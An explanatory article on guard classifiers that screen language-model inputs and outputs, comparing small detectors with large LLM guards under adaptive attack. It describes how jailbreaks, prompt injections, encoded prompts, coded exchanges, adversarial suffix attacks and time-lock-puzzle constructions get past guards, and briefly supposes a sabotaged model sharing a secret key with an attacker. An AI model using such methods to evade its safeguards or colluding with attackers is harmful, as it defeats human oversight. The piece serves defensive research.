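# Small safety classifiers and large language-model guards under adaptive attack

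## Guard classifiers, their sizes and the attacker who adapts

A guard is a separate classifier that reads what a user sends to a large language model, or what the model is about to return, and blocks whatever it classes as dangerous. The language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and its developer trains it to decline harmful requests. Developers often add a guard because users have found many ways around that training. Guards are also called guardrails, safeguards or moderation models. The language model behind the guard is called the protected model.

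The largest guards are at least several hundred times the size of the smallest. The smallest in common use has some tens of millions of parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training, and the largest have tens of billions. Larger guards are slower and more expensive to run. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports that the paper's own small detector took about 15 milliseconds per verdict, while Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta fine-tuned as a guard, took about 787 milliseconds and did about 23 times as much arithmetic. A developer who pays for a larger guard will want to know whether it works better, especially against an attacker who knows that the guard is there and keeps changing the attack until something passes. It is hard to establish whether size helps against that attacker, partly because small and large guards usually differ in much besides size.

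### Where a guard sits and what it looks for

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guards against jailbreaks and sorts the guards by whether they act before the protected model receives the input, while it computes, or after it answers. An input guard can stop a request before the protected model processes it. An output guard reads the answer, which may reveal a harmful purpose that the request concealed. Guards that act during the computation include activation probes, which are very small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations instead of text.

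An output guard can miss harmful content if the user and the protected model agree on a code, because the answer can look like nonsense or small talk to a reader who has not seen the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trained their input guard to block attempts to set up coded communication. An exchange classifier handles the problem more directly, since it judges the output together with the input that produced it.

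The guard is one of two obstacles in an attacker's way, the other being the protected model's own training. Wang and colleagues write this as a conjunction. Let P be the attacker's prompt, R the response and G the harmful goal. An attack on a system with an input guard succeeds only if

Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

where Assess is the guard's verdict and Judge is a test of whether the response serves the goal. For an output guard, Assess(R) takes the place of Assess(P). A prompt can therefore pass the guard and still fail, because the protected model declines or gives a useless answer. The same guard will look stronger in front of a model that refuses more.

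Attacks come in two kinds, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The model card (the documentation a developer publishes with a model) for Meta's small detector *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* defines a jailbreak as malicious instructions meant to override a model's built-in safety features. A prompt injection manipulates untrusted data in the model's context, such as a web page or an email, so that the model carries out instructions nobody with authority gave it. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in an injection. The injected instruction need not mention anything harmful. For example, it might tell the model to forward a document, which looks like a routine office request.

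A guard trained to recognise dangerous subjects may not flag that order. Conversely, Meta's detector checks only whether a prompt tries to override the developer's or user's instructions, not whether its content is harmful, so it isn't designed to catch a dangerous question asked plainly.

### Three ways of turning text into a verdict

Small detectors, of roughly 20 to 400 million parameters, usually start from an encoder like BERT, which takes text as input but doesn't generate any. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, and an embedding layer, essentially a look-up table, supplies a vector for each. A stack of layers then updates each token's vector with information from the tokens on both sides of it. Finally, a classification head, a small layer added for the task, maps a summary of the text to one number per label. With outputs z₀ for benign and z₁ for malicious, the guard's score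 is exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)), a value between 0 and 1 that the network computes in a single pass.

Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 works this way and comes in two sizes, 22M and 86M. Both label a prompt "benign" or "malicious". The security company Protect AI describes a similar detector in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*. It built the detector on Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base encoder and trained it on English prompt injections, and it says the detector does not detect jailbreaks. Li and Liu used the same encoder. They trained their detector on 61,089 benign and 15,666 injection samples, then fed it every token in its vocabulary one at a time to find those it flagged on their own. They used a language model to write 1,000 harmless texts with those tokens, added the texts to the training data and retrained from scratch. They first called the detector InjecGuard, and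 Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version as *PIGuard*.

The sizes in the names of these detectors count only part of the network. Microsoft's model card *mdeberta v3 base*, for the multilingual encoder used in the larger Prompt Guard 2, lists 86 million parameters in the backbone and another 190 million in the embedding layer, which holds a vector for each of 250,000 tokens. Keras' documentation, *DebertaV3Backbone model*, puts the total at 278 million, compared with 184 million for the English base encoder and 71 million for the extra-small one used in the 22M guard. Looking up a vector takes almost no computation, so the backbone figure is a fair guide to how much computation a guard needs, but it can mislead when comparing the total sizes of guards. A 27-billion-parameter guard is about 1,200 times as large as the backbone of the smallest Prompt Guard, but about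 380 times as large as its full network.

LLM guards are generative language models, usually with 1 to 30 billion parameters, that write their verdict as text. The developer places the conversation inside a template that states the task, the forbidden categories and the answer format. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) trained Qwen3Guard to answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", to name the category of harm and, when it judges a response, to state whether that response was a refusal. Formats vary across developers, so Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, had to write a parser for plain yes-or-no answers, scores inside tags, and lines declaring a text safe or unsafe. Because LLM guards generate text, they can also fail in a way that encoders cannot. Two of the ten guards Young tested sometimes produced harmful content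 instead of a verdict.

LLM guards increasingly receive their rules at the time of use. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes fine-tuned versions of the company's open models that take one or more written policies along with the text to judge. Harsh (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter version in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. The French developer Mistral released a smaller guard of this kind in August 2026. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it accepts a policy phrased as a plain-language question and needs no retraining when the policy changes. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) describes a guard that can write out its reasoning before it scores or return only the score.

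The third family is frontier-derived classifiers, which a developer fine-tunes from its own current models so that the guard can grow with the model it protects. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a later version from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a model without safety training generate requests and answers to match it. They then multiplied the examples using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and added pools of harmless text to help reduce false alarms.

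Their input guard predicts a label as its next token, much as an LLM guard does. The output guard works differently, because users expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it. A linear layer on top of the network estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will prove harmful. For a text of T tokens t with label y, training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′)), summed over T′ = 1 to T.

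The first term is ordinary next-token prediction, weighted by λ, and acts as a regulariser. The second penalises a wrong estimate at each point in the text. The system stops the stream if the estimate crosses a set threshold. A variant uses the highest estimate so far, because stopping is irreversible.

The table lists the main guards in each family. The date for Prompt Guard 2 comes from *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, an entry in LLM Reference's model directory, and the encoder totals come from the Keras documentation.

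| Guard | Parameters | Task | Base and training data | Released | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | 22M backbone, 71M in all | Injections and jailbreaks in inputs | DeBERTa-xsmall; public datasets, synthetic injections, red-teaming data | April 2025 | Meta, LLM Reference |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 86M backbone, 278M in all | Same, in several languages | mDeBERTa-base; same kinds of data | April 2025 | Meta, LLM Reference |
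| Protect AI detector, v2 | 86M backbone, 184M in all | Injections in English inputs | DeBERTa-v3-base; public datasets and injections modelled on papers and competitions | 2024 | Protect AI |
| PIGuard | 86M backbone, 184M in all | Injections in inputs | DeBERTa-v3-base; about 77,000 samples | October 2024, as InjecGuard | Li and Liu |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 1B and 8B; 12B | Harmful inputs and outputs | Fine-tuned Llama models | Version 3 by October 2024, version 4 by October 2025 | Young, Qwen |
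| ShieldGemma | 2B, 9B, 27B | Harmful content | Google's Gemma models | 2024 | Young, Qwen |
| WildGuard | 7B | Harmful inputs and outputs | Fine-tuned language model | 2024 | Young, Qwen |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Harmful inputs and outputs; jailbreaks in inputs | Qwen3 models; 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic samples | By October 2025 | Qwen |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | Content under a supplied policy | OpenAI's gpt-oss models | By April 2026 | OpenAI, Harsh |
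| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8B | Harm and other written criteria | Human annotations; synthetic data informed by red-teaming | April 2026 | IBM Research |
| Shieldstral | About 3B | Text and images under a supplied policy | Open-weights model; policy arrives at the time of use | August 2026 | Mistral |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Not public | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Haiku; synthetic data from a constitution, pools of harmless text | 2025 | Sharma and colleagues |

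### Static tests, adaptive attacks and refusal rates

A static test runs a guard on a fixed set of prompts that nobody optimised against it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the attack to get past that particular guard. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether a guard recognises known types of attack. However, they overstate the guard's robustness, because an adaptive attacker can try everything in the fixed set and then try something new. Developers of small detectors acknowledge their vulnerability to adaptive attacks. *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta's model card for the first version of its detector, states that the detector is not immune to them, and the second version's card lists the same weakness first among its limitations.

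How well an attacker can adapt to a guard depends on access, feedback and budget. An attacker with white-box access has the guard's weights and can compute how each small change to a prompt would change the score. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and observe the result. (Wang and colleagues instead use the two terms for the guard's access to the protected model.) Some black-box attackers see a numerical score, some see only whether the text was blocked, and others see only the final answer and must guess whether the guard or the protected model refused. Budget can be measured in queries, computing time or hours of human work. An attack result is hard to interpret unless all three conditions are reported.

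The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or target requests that succeed. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of ten harmful requests and one attempt per request works, the success rate is 1% by attempts but 100% by requests. Wang and colleagues distinguish the attack success rate, which requires a harmful response from the whole system, from the share of attacks that get past the guard. Sharma and colleagues focused on a rarer and more serious event, the universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that draws detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful queries in a domain. A guard can occasionally let attacks through even if no universal jailbreak exists.

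Each of these figures depends on where the guard's operator sets the threshold, the score above which the guard blocks. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more benign traffic. The refusal rate is the share of benign traffic that the guard blocks at the chosen threshold. Many papers call it the false positive rate.

A guard that refuses 0.05% of benign requests blocks 500 in a million, and one that refuses 15% blocks 150,000. If the second guard also stops more attacks, it may recognise attacks better, or it may just block more of everything. A guard that blocked all traffic would have an attack success rate of zero. To compare two guards fairly, a tester has to adjust their thresholds until both block the same share of benign traffic, then count the attacks that get through.

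In Li and Liu's tests, the first Prompt Guard caught 97% of the attacks but also flagged 73% of ordinary benign prompts. The false-positive rate also depends on which benign prompts are tested. Protect AI's detector flagged about 14% of those ordinary prompts, but 43% of 339 harmless prompts that Li and Liu wrote around words common in attacks, such as "ignore". A rate measured on real users is more informative for a deployed system. Sharma and colleagues report that their later guards raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests.

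### What changes along with size

Comparing the guards in the table by parameter count and by which ones attackers defeat would not isolate the effect of size. The small detectors mostly look for injected instructions and the LLM guards mostly for harmful content, so a comparison on either task favours the family trained for it. In Li and Liu's injection tests, Llama Guard 3 recognised only 28% of the attacks, while their far smaller detector recognised 77%. However, Li and Liu had prompted Llama Guard 3 to detect injections, a task for which Meta had not fine-tuned it. The small detector would be at a disadvantage on a set of plainly worded harmful questions.

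Training can matter more than size, even when the task stays the same. The first Prompt Guard and the larger Prompt Guard 2 share an encoder and an 86M backbone. On a private set of English jailbreaks, with the refusal rate held at 1%, the old version caught 21.2% and the new one 97.5%. Meta had enlarged the training data and changed the loss function to penalise overconfident scores on benign prompts, and it credits the loss function for the improvement. This was Meta's own static test, so it doesn't measure performance under adaptive attack, but it shows how much detection can change with the same number of parameters. IBM's guards are a less dramatic example. Versions 3.3 and 4.1 of Granite Guardian both have 8 billion parameters. According to Ollama (2026), a distributor of open models, the newer one scores slightly lower on unfamiliar safety data (0.79 against 0.81) and far higher at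 checking whether an answer meets several instructions at once (0.844 against 0.458).

Developers also disagree about what counts as harmful. Qwen built the "controversial" label for this reason and lets an operator treat such cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching the 8B guard from strict to loose, without changing the network, raises its F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, from 68.9 to 82.8 on one benchmark and lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another. The two benchmarks define harm differently, and a guard that shares a benchmark's definition will look more capable than one that does not.

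Guards also differ in how much text they can read at once. Prompt Guard 2 takes 512 tokens, a few hundred words. Meta advises operators to split longer inputs and scan the pieces in parallel, so no single verdict covers the whole text. The sample code on Protect AI's card cuts the input off at 512 tokens. LLM guards can read much more. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) lists a window of 32,000 tokens and the ability to judge a prompt and its response as a pair. LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research* gives 128,000 tokens for version 3.3, though only 8,000 for version 4.1. If a large guard detects an attack spread over a long conversation and a small detector misses it, the cause may be the window size rather than the number of parameters.

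The families also differ in access, which directly affects adaptive attacks. Anyone can download Prompt Guard, Qwen3Guard or Shieldstral and study it with white-box methods. Anthropic keeps its classifiers on its own servers, and Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to protect the system. These private classifiers are both derived from a larger model and harder to study, so a failed attack alone is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

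Comparing models from one developer removes most of these differences, but seldom all of them. Meta's two detectors come from the same project and look for the same attacks, but the 22M version uses an encoder without multilingual pretraining, because that encoder has no multilingual version. A gap between the two on German or Hindi prompts therefore reflects the base model's pretraining languages as well as its size. Qwen3Guard allows a cleaner comparison because its three sizes share a model family and a safety policy.

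## What theory says about a guard weaker than the model it protects

A small guard may be unable to interpret some requests that the protected model can, which is one reason to expect size to matter. Suppose a user writes in a rare language that the protected model learned in training and the guard did not. The guard can't distinguish harmful requests in that language from harmless ones. It will block both equally often, so its verdict gives no information about whether a request is harmful.

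Suppose the guard blocks a share c of harmful texts of this kind and a share r of harmless ones. If no calculation the guard can perform separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones, then c = r. If the best calculation it can perform separates them by a small margin δ, then c is at most r + δ. Lowering the blocking threshold raises c and r together.

The argument depends on the capability gap between the guard and the protected model, not on the guard's size. A guard that worked well may become too weak when the developer upgrades the protected model. A larger guard helps only if it can interpret text that the smaller one could not.

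The guard can still block any text it cannot read, since noticing that a text is strange takes much less ability than working out what it means. This also blocks people's strange but harmless text, such as data files or messages in rare languages. If such text makes up 0.1% of benign traffic, blocking all of it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the refusal rate. This rule would be unworkable for a service that handles mostly data files. If there is also an output guard, the attacker has to disguise the answer too, and heavy disguise may make the answer worse.

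Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that a guard can, in principle, block everything unfamiliar and still rarely block a permitted output. For any small number δ, some finite list of outputs accounts for more than 1 − δ of what a model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs on that list will let through no forbidden output, and it will block a permitted one less than a share δ of the time. However, building this guard requires knowing which outputs on the list are permitted, and no general method can determine this for an undecidable policy, meaning one that no algorithm can apply correctly in every case. Amer and colleagues also show that if the model can produce every finite text, a guard that lets through no forbidden text under such a policy must block infinitely many permitted texts. This limit applies to guards of every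 size, so it gives no reason to prefer a large one.

### A proof that an attack can look like ordinary text

To defeat a guard that blocks everything strange, an attacker needs a prompt that looks ordinary but carries a hidden request. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such prompts exist for some models. A revised version appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

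Informally, the main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way of writing attack prompts that draw harmful answers from it, and any input guard that runs much faster than the model will fail to tell these prompts from the harmless ones. The source must be varied because a guard could memorise a short list of permitted questions. The guard must also let most harmless prompts through, so it cannot block everything.

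The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and the revised version adds one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a solver a chosen number of steps, t, which the solver must carry out one after another. In the best-known example, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p · q

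by squaring a number t times. The maker knows the secret primes p and q and can take a shortcut. Nobody has proved that a solver without the primes has no shortcut, but cryptographers have worked with the assumption for decades.

Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in the random choices a language model makes when it writes a prompt. The language model picks each token partly at random, and a puzzle that looks random can replace the random numbers behind those picks. The resulting prompt reads like any other from the same source. In the proof, the protected model recovers the random choices from the prompt, solves the puzzle and finds the request. A guard without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot detect that the prompt contains one.

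### How far the proof reaches

The theorem applies only when the guard takes far fewer steps than the model. If the model takes about t steps per token, the guard must take fewer than about t^ε, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if t is a trillion and ε is one half, the limit is about a million steps, a million times fewer than the model takes. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) state the gap in the same form and give Llama Guard as the typical industrial example. Ball and colleagues argue that the gap is realistic because the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 is much smaller than models like GPT-5. But a 12-billion-parameter guard is only about 80 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a fixed ratio like that.

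Parameter count is also a poor measure of the relevant resource, which is sequential computation. The definition of a time-lock puzzle limits the solver's sequential steps but allows it many parallel processors. The parameters within a network's layer mostly work in parallel, so widening the network adds few sequential steps. A guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, as one of IBM's can, gains sequential steps without adding parameters.

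The protected model in the proof is also odd. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to recover the random choices behind a prompt and solve puzzles in them, and the 2025 version concedes that the constructed model's behaviour may be contrived. In reply, it cites a weakness in Ethereum contracts that looked artificial until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a similar attack on a guard is. The revised version argues more strongly that an outside party who cannot inspect a model needs a guard that works for every model, so one counterexample defeats a general guarantee. This matters more for an auditor than for a developer who trained both the guard and the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as covering any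 filter-based system, which is broader than the theorem establishes.

Other results in the two papers suggest that a guard as strong as the model might still fail. If the protected model shares a secret key with the attacker, as a sabotaged model might, no guard that runs in polynomial time can recognise the attack prompts, even one more powerful than the model. A separate theorem on output guards also covers guards that run longer than the model, but only for outputs whose harm emerges after a computation too long for any such guard. It therefore has little bearing on plainly written dangerous instructions. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires resources comparable to the model's own and access to its internals. Their theorems support the claim that much weaker outside guards can fail, but do not show that a guard of equal strength would succeed.

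Access to the protected model's internals may matter more than the guard's size. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external guards for ignoring the information in those internals. An activation probe uses that information after the model has interpreted the input. It could therefore detect a request that a much larger text-reading guard cannot decode, if the probe can recognise the decoded meaning in the activations.

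Ball and colleagues also ran a small static test on real guards. They gave 1,097 published jailbreak prompts to Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (2 billion), first as written and then under five simple encodings. About 34% of the plain prompts got past Llama Guard and 79% got past ShieldGemma. Depending on the encoding, 66% to 88% of the encoded prompts got past Llama Guard and 78% to 92% got past ShieldGemma. Under the encoding that got the most prompts past Llama Guard, its lead over the smaller guard shrank from 45 percentage points to 4.

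That pattern fits the capability-gap argument, since a larger guard has little advantage on text that neither guard can decode. However, the two guards come from different developers, and the paper reports no refusal rate on benign traffic. The attack also requires the protected model to decode the request and answer it, and the paper gives two examples of this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike the prompts in the theorem, simple encodings look strange, so a guard that blocked text it couldn't decode could have stopped many of the encoded prompts.

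### Looking for holes in the last layer

The theorem concerns a model built for the proof. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, instead tried to verify particular guards mathematically. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a text into a vector x of d numbers, which its classification head scores as

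f(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let τ be the guard's threshold.

Checking every possible harmful text is impossible, so Kezins and colleagues checked a region of vectors. They ran 10,000 harmful examples from the ToxiGen dataset through each classifier and collected the resulting vectors. They rotated the axes to fit the points tightly, then recorded the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ along each axis i. These limits define a hyper-rectangle, a box in d dimensions that contains all the points. In a second version, they grouped nearby points into clusters and drew a box around each cluster.

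A box contains infinitely many vectors, but one calculation settles whether the guard would flag them all. The sigmoid always rises as its input rises, so the lowest score in the box lies where w · x + b is smallest. That sum has a separate term for each axis, and each term can be minimised on its own: take lᵢ if the weight wᵢ is positive and uᵢ if it is negative. The smallest value is therefore

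z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above τ, the guard flags every vector in the box. Otherwise it misses at least one. For example, suppose there are two axes with weights 2 and −1, b = 0, and the box runs from 1 to 3 on the first axis and from 0 to 4 on the second. The middle of the box, (2, 2), scores 0.88, but the worst corner, (1, 4), scores 0.12. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard misses that corner, whether or not any real text produces a vector near it.

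Every box configuration failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds the researchers tried. The balanced threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms, and the cautious one is low enough to catch every harmful text in a small test set.

The finding is less informative than it sounds, because running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts was enough to show that they miss some harmful ones. The lowest scores among the harmful examples inside the boxes were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below even the cautious thresholds. A single box drawn around all 10,000 points has to contain these missed examples, so it could not have passed.

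The uniform failure doesn't show whether size matters, but the paper also reports finer measures. Kezins and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clouds, to the harmful vectors and calculated how much of the mixture scored above the threshold. The head is linear before the sigmoid, so the scores from each cloud form a bell curve, and the share above the threshold can be calculated directly. The table shows this "certified coverage" alongside the results on 100 harmful and 100 benign test texts. The refusal rates are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

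| Measure | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring a random harmful text above a random benign one (AUC) | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Balanced threshold: harmful test texts caught | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Balanced threshold: refusal rate | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Balanced threshold: certified coverage | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Cautious threshold: refusal rate | 59% | 83% | 3% |
| Cautious threshold: certified coverage | 100% | 98% | 80% |

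GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the balanced threshold and BERT at the cautious one, but both block many benign texts. BERT reaches 100% only by blocking 59 of the 100 benign texts, while Llama reaches 80% and blocks 3. Llama, the largest classifier, therefore has the best balance, although one small test on toxic language is weak evidence about the effect of size. The coverage figures also fit poorly with the measured results. BERT caught 86% of the harmful test texts, but its certified coverage was 55%. The mixtures also differ in shape, because the researchers could not fit the fuller kind with more than one cloud to Llama's longer vectors.

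The boxes also fitted the largest model worst. When Kezins and colleagues built a single box from 9,900 examples and tested it on 100 new harmful ones, it contained 83% of them for GPT-2 and only 23% for Llama. They attribute this to Llama spreading its representations of harm more widely. Part of the drop would occur anyway, because a point is outside the box if it falls outside the range of the 9,900 examples on even one axis, and Llama's vectors have 4,096 axes. If the coordinates varied independently, the box would contain only about 44% of new points from the same distribution.

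A hole in this space need not correspond to any text. Perhaps no sentence produces the numbers at the worst corner, and the researchers have no way to turn them back into words. The low-scoring ToxiGen examples are real texts that the classifiers miss, but ordinary testing finds those. A box that passed would also give only limited assurance, because the calculation covers only the head. An attacker could reword a harmful request until the earlier layers place it outside the box.

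### The price of finding a hole

Two guards can both be bypassed and still differ greatly in how many attempts it takes. If one attempt in 100 passes the first guard and one in 100,000 passes the second, an attacker who guesses at random needs an average of 100 attempts against the first and 100,000 against the second. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts, and the reduction may differ between the guards.

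Amer and colleagues give a simple formula that shows why ordinary accuracy is not enough to judge a guard. Let a be the chance that a given use comes from an attacker, s the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and d the least damage such an output does. The expected loss per use is at least a · s · d, however rarely the guard errs on normal traffic. A larger guard reduces this bound only if it lowers s, and none of these theorems gives a value of s for a guard of 22 million or 27 billion parameters. Estimating s requires attacking guards of different sizes at the same refusal rate and recording how much effort it takes to break each one.

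## Experiments that change only the size of the classifier

To isolate the effect of size, a researcher has to train one kind of classifier at several sizes on the same data, then attack each one in the same way. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* with classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a range that covers the small detectors and most LLM guards.

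### One recipe at many sizes

Howe and colleagues built classifiers from two families of generative language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is a set of research models in ten sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ in little besides size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models are newer and more capable, but Alibaba has not released their training data, and the models may differ in more than size. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with a classification head, then trained the model for three passes over 20,000 labelled examples.

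Each classifier learned one of six tasks. In two standard tasks, Spam and IMDB, the classifier decides whether an email is spam and whether a film review is positive. In PasswordMatch it checks whether two passwords in a prompt are identical, and in WordLength it picks the longer of two words. In Helpful and Harmless it reads two conversations and picks the one in which an AI assistant was more helpful or less harmful. Harmless is the closest to a guard's work, although a guard judges one conversation at a time. Classifiers of every size exceeded 85% accuracy on the first four tasks, but none reached 75% on Helpful or Harmless, where guessing would score about 50%.

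Howe and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified examples that the attack turns into errors. If they counted every mistake under attack, a large classifier might look more robust only because it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary text. On the Spam task, a successful attack can make spam pass as ordinary email or cause ordinary email to be labelled as spam, but someone attacking a guard usually wants only the first kind of error. The paper also reports accuracy on ordinary text instead of a refusal rate, so it doesn't show whether classifiers of different sizes would block equal shares of benign traffic.

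The researchers used three attacks, each of which adds a short string to the end of a text. The string is tailored to that particular text, which makes the test demanding.

| Attack | Access | Feedback to the attacker | Budget per text in the first experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomToken | Black-box | Whether the label changed | 1,280 tries |
| BEAST | Black-box | The classifier's score | 25 steps |
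| GCG | White-box | Calculations on the classifier's weights | 10 steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch; 2 on the other tasks |

Most of the results come from GCG, the strongest of the three attacks. Its budget varies by task because the researchers wanted to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, where differences between classifier sizes would disappear. Success rates can therefore be compared across sizes within a task, but not across tasks.

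### Size without adversarial training

The effect of classifier size varied by task, which weakens the case for larger guards. On IMDB, GCG succeeded on almost 100% of texts against the smallest Pythia classifier and on less than 20% against the largest. On Spam, the attack worked better against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference.

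The Qwen2.5 results were just as mixed. Larger classifiers resisted attacks somewhat better on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. Robustness also differed less between sizes than it did in Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models span a smaller range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set, which includes much text written by larger models, also contributes. If so, the Pythia results on IMDB may overstate what a developer would gain from a larger guard today, since developers now build guards on models that resemble Qwen2.5 more than Pythia.

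Another test used Qwen2.5 chat models instead of classifiers. The researchers attacked harmful questions that a chat model had refused, and another language model judged whether the chat model now answered them. In this test, robustness rose steadily with model size, which the researchers attribute to the safety training that the chat models had received and the classifiers had not.

They also varied the attacker's budget, and success rose smoothly with it at every size. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the computation the attacker spends, the relationship is roughly

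log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b.

The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so the odds grow in proportion to κ^a. The slope a measures how quickly the odds rise as the attacker spends more. With a hypothetical a of 0.5, an attacker who spends four times as much doubles the odds, which raises a 1% success rate to about 2%.

For this analysis, Howe and colleagues measured the attacker's computation as a share of the computation originally used to train the underlying model. Each attack step runs the classifier, so a step takes more computation against a larger classifier, and dividing by the training computation makes the sizes comparable. On this scale, attack success often rose more slowly with added computation when the classifier was larger. That held for GCG against Pythia on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, but size hardly mattered on PasswordMatch and WordLength. With BEAST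 on Spam, attack success rose faster against the larger classifiers.

Larger Pythia classifiers took more attack steps to break, whereas Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took about the same number. The number of steps is the more relevant measure for a guard that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer pays for the computation behind each verdict and the attacker is limited mainly by how many attempts the service allows.

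### Training on the attacks

Developers seldom deploy a guard that has never seen an attack. Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacks against its own current version and repeating the process. Howe and colleagues ran it in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the classifier as it currently stands.
2. Add the attacked texts, with their true labels, to a growing pool.
3. Train on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from the ordinary training data.
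4. Save a copy of the classifier for later testing and start the next round.

The first round mixes 200 attacked texts with 800 ordinary ones. From the fourth round on, the proportions are reversed, and the selection favours recent attacks and those the classifier still gets wrong. The attack grows stronger, from 8 GCG steps in the early rounds to 64 at the end, because a classifier soon learns to resist an attack of fixed strength. The researchers gave the smallest Pythia classifier 60 rounds and the largest 5, so that each size would use a similar amount of computation.

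The training made classifiers of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5%. The classifiers also withstood a GCG attack of 128 steps, twice as many as in any attack they had trained against. Their accuracy on ordinary text stayed level or improved.

Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of training, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. All sizes improved at about the same rate, so classifiers that started with an advantage kept it, and the gap between sizes didn't widen.

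In the single-author preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) analyzed the data that Howe and colleagues had released, after publicly registering the analysis and before looking at the outcomes. For each of eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale calculated how much computation it took to reduce GCG's success rate on Spam to 10% while keeping accuracy on ordinary text within two percentage points of its starting value.

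The required computation grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest classifier in the analysis is about 340 times the size of the smallest, so this works out to about 33 times as much computation. The number of training examples fell as N^−0.42, so the largest classifier needed about a twelfth as many as the smallest. Adversarial training took only about 0.3% as much computation as the original training for the smallest classifier and 0.03% for the largest. On the three other tasks that Canale analysed, the exponents were between 0.35 and 0.49, though the WordLength estimate was too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

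The main weakness is that the training schedule changed with size. Small classifiers trained for more rounds against an attack that strengthened more slowly, which may have overstated the resources needed to protect them. If so, the true exponent is higher. Only the four smallest sizes shared a schedule, and their estimated exponent of 0.25 is too imprecise to show whether this happened, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

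The larger classifier is usually harder to break after the same number of rounds of training on attacks, but the smaller one can be harder to break for the same amount of computation, because it gets through many more rounds. This training takes a fraction of a percent of the computation used in the original training, so most developers who can afford to build a large guard can also afford to train it on attacks. Running the guard on every request is likely to cost more.

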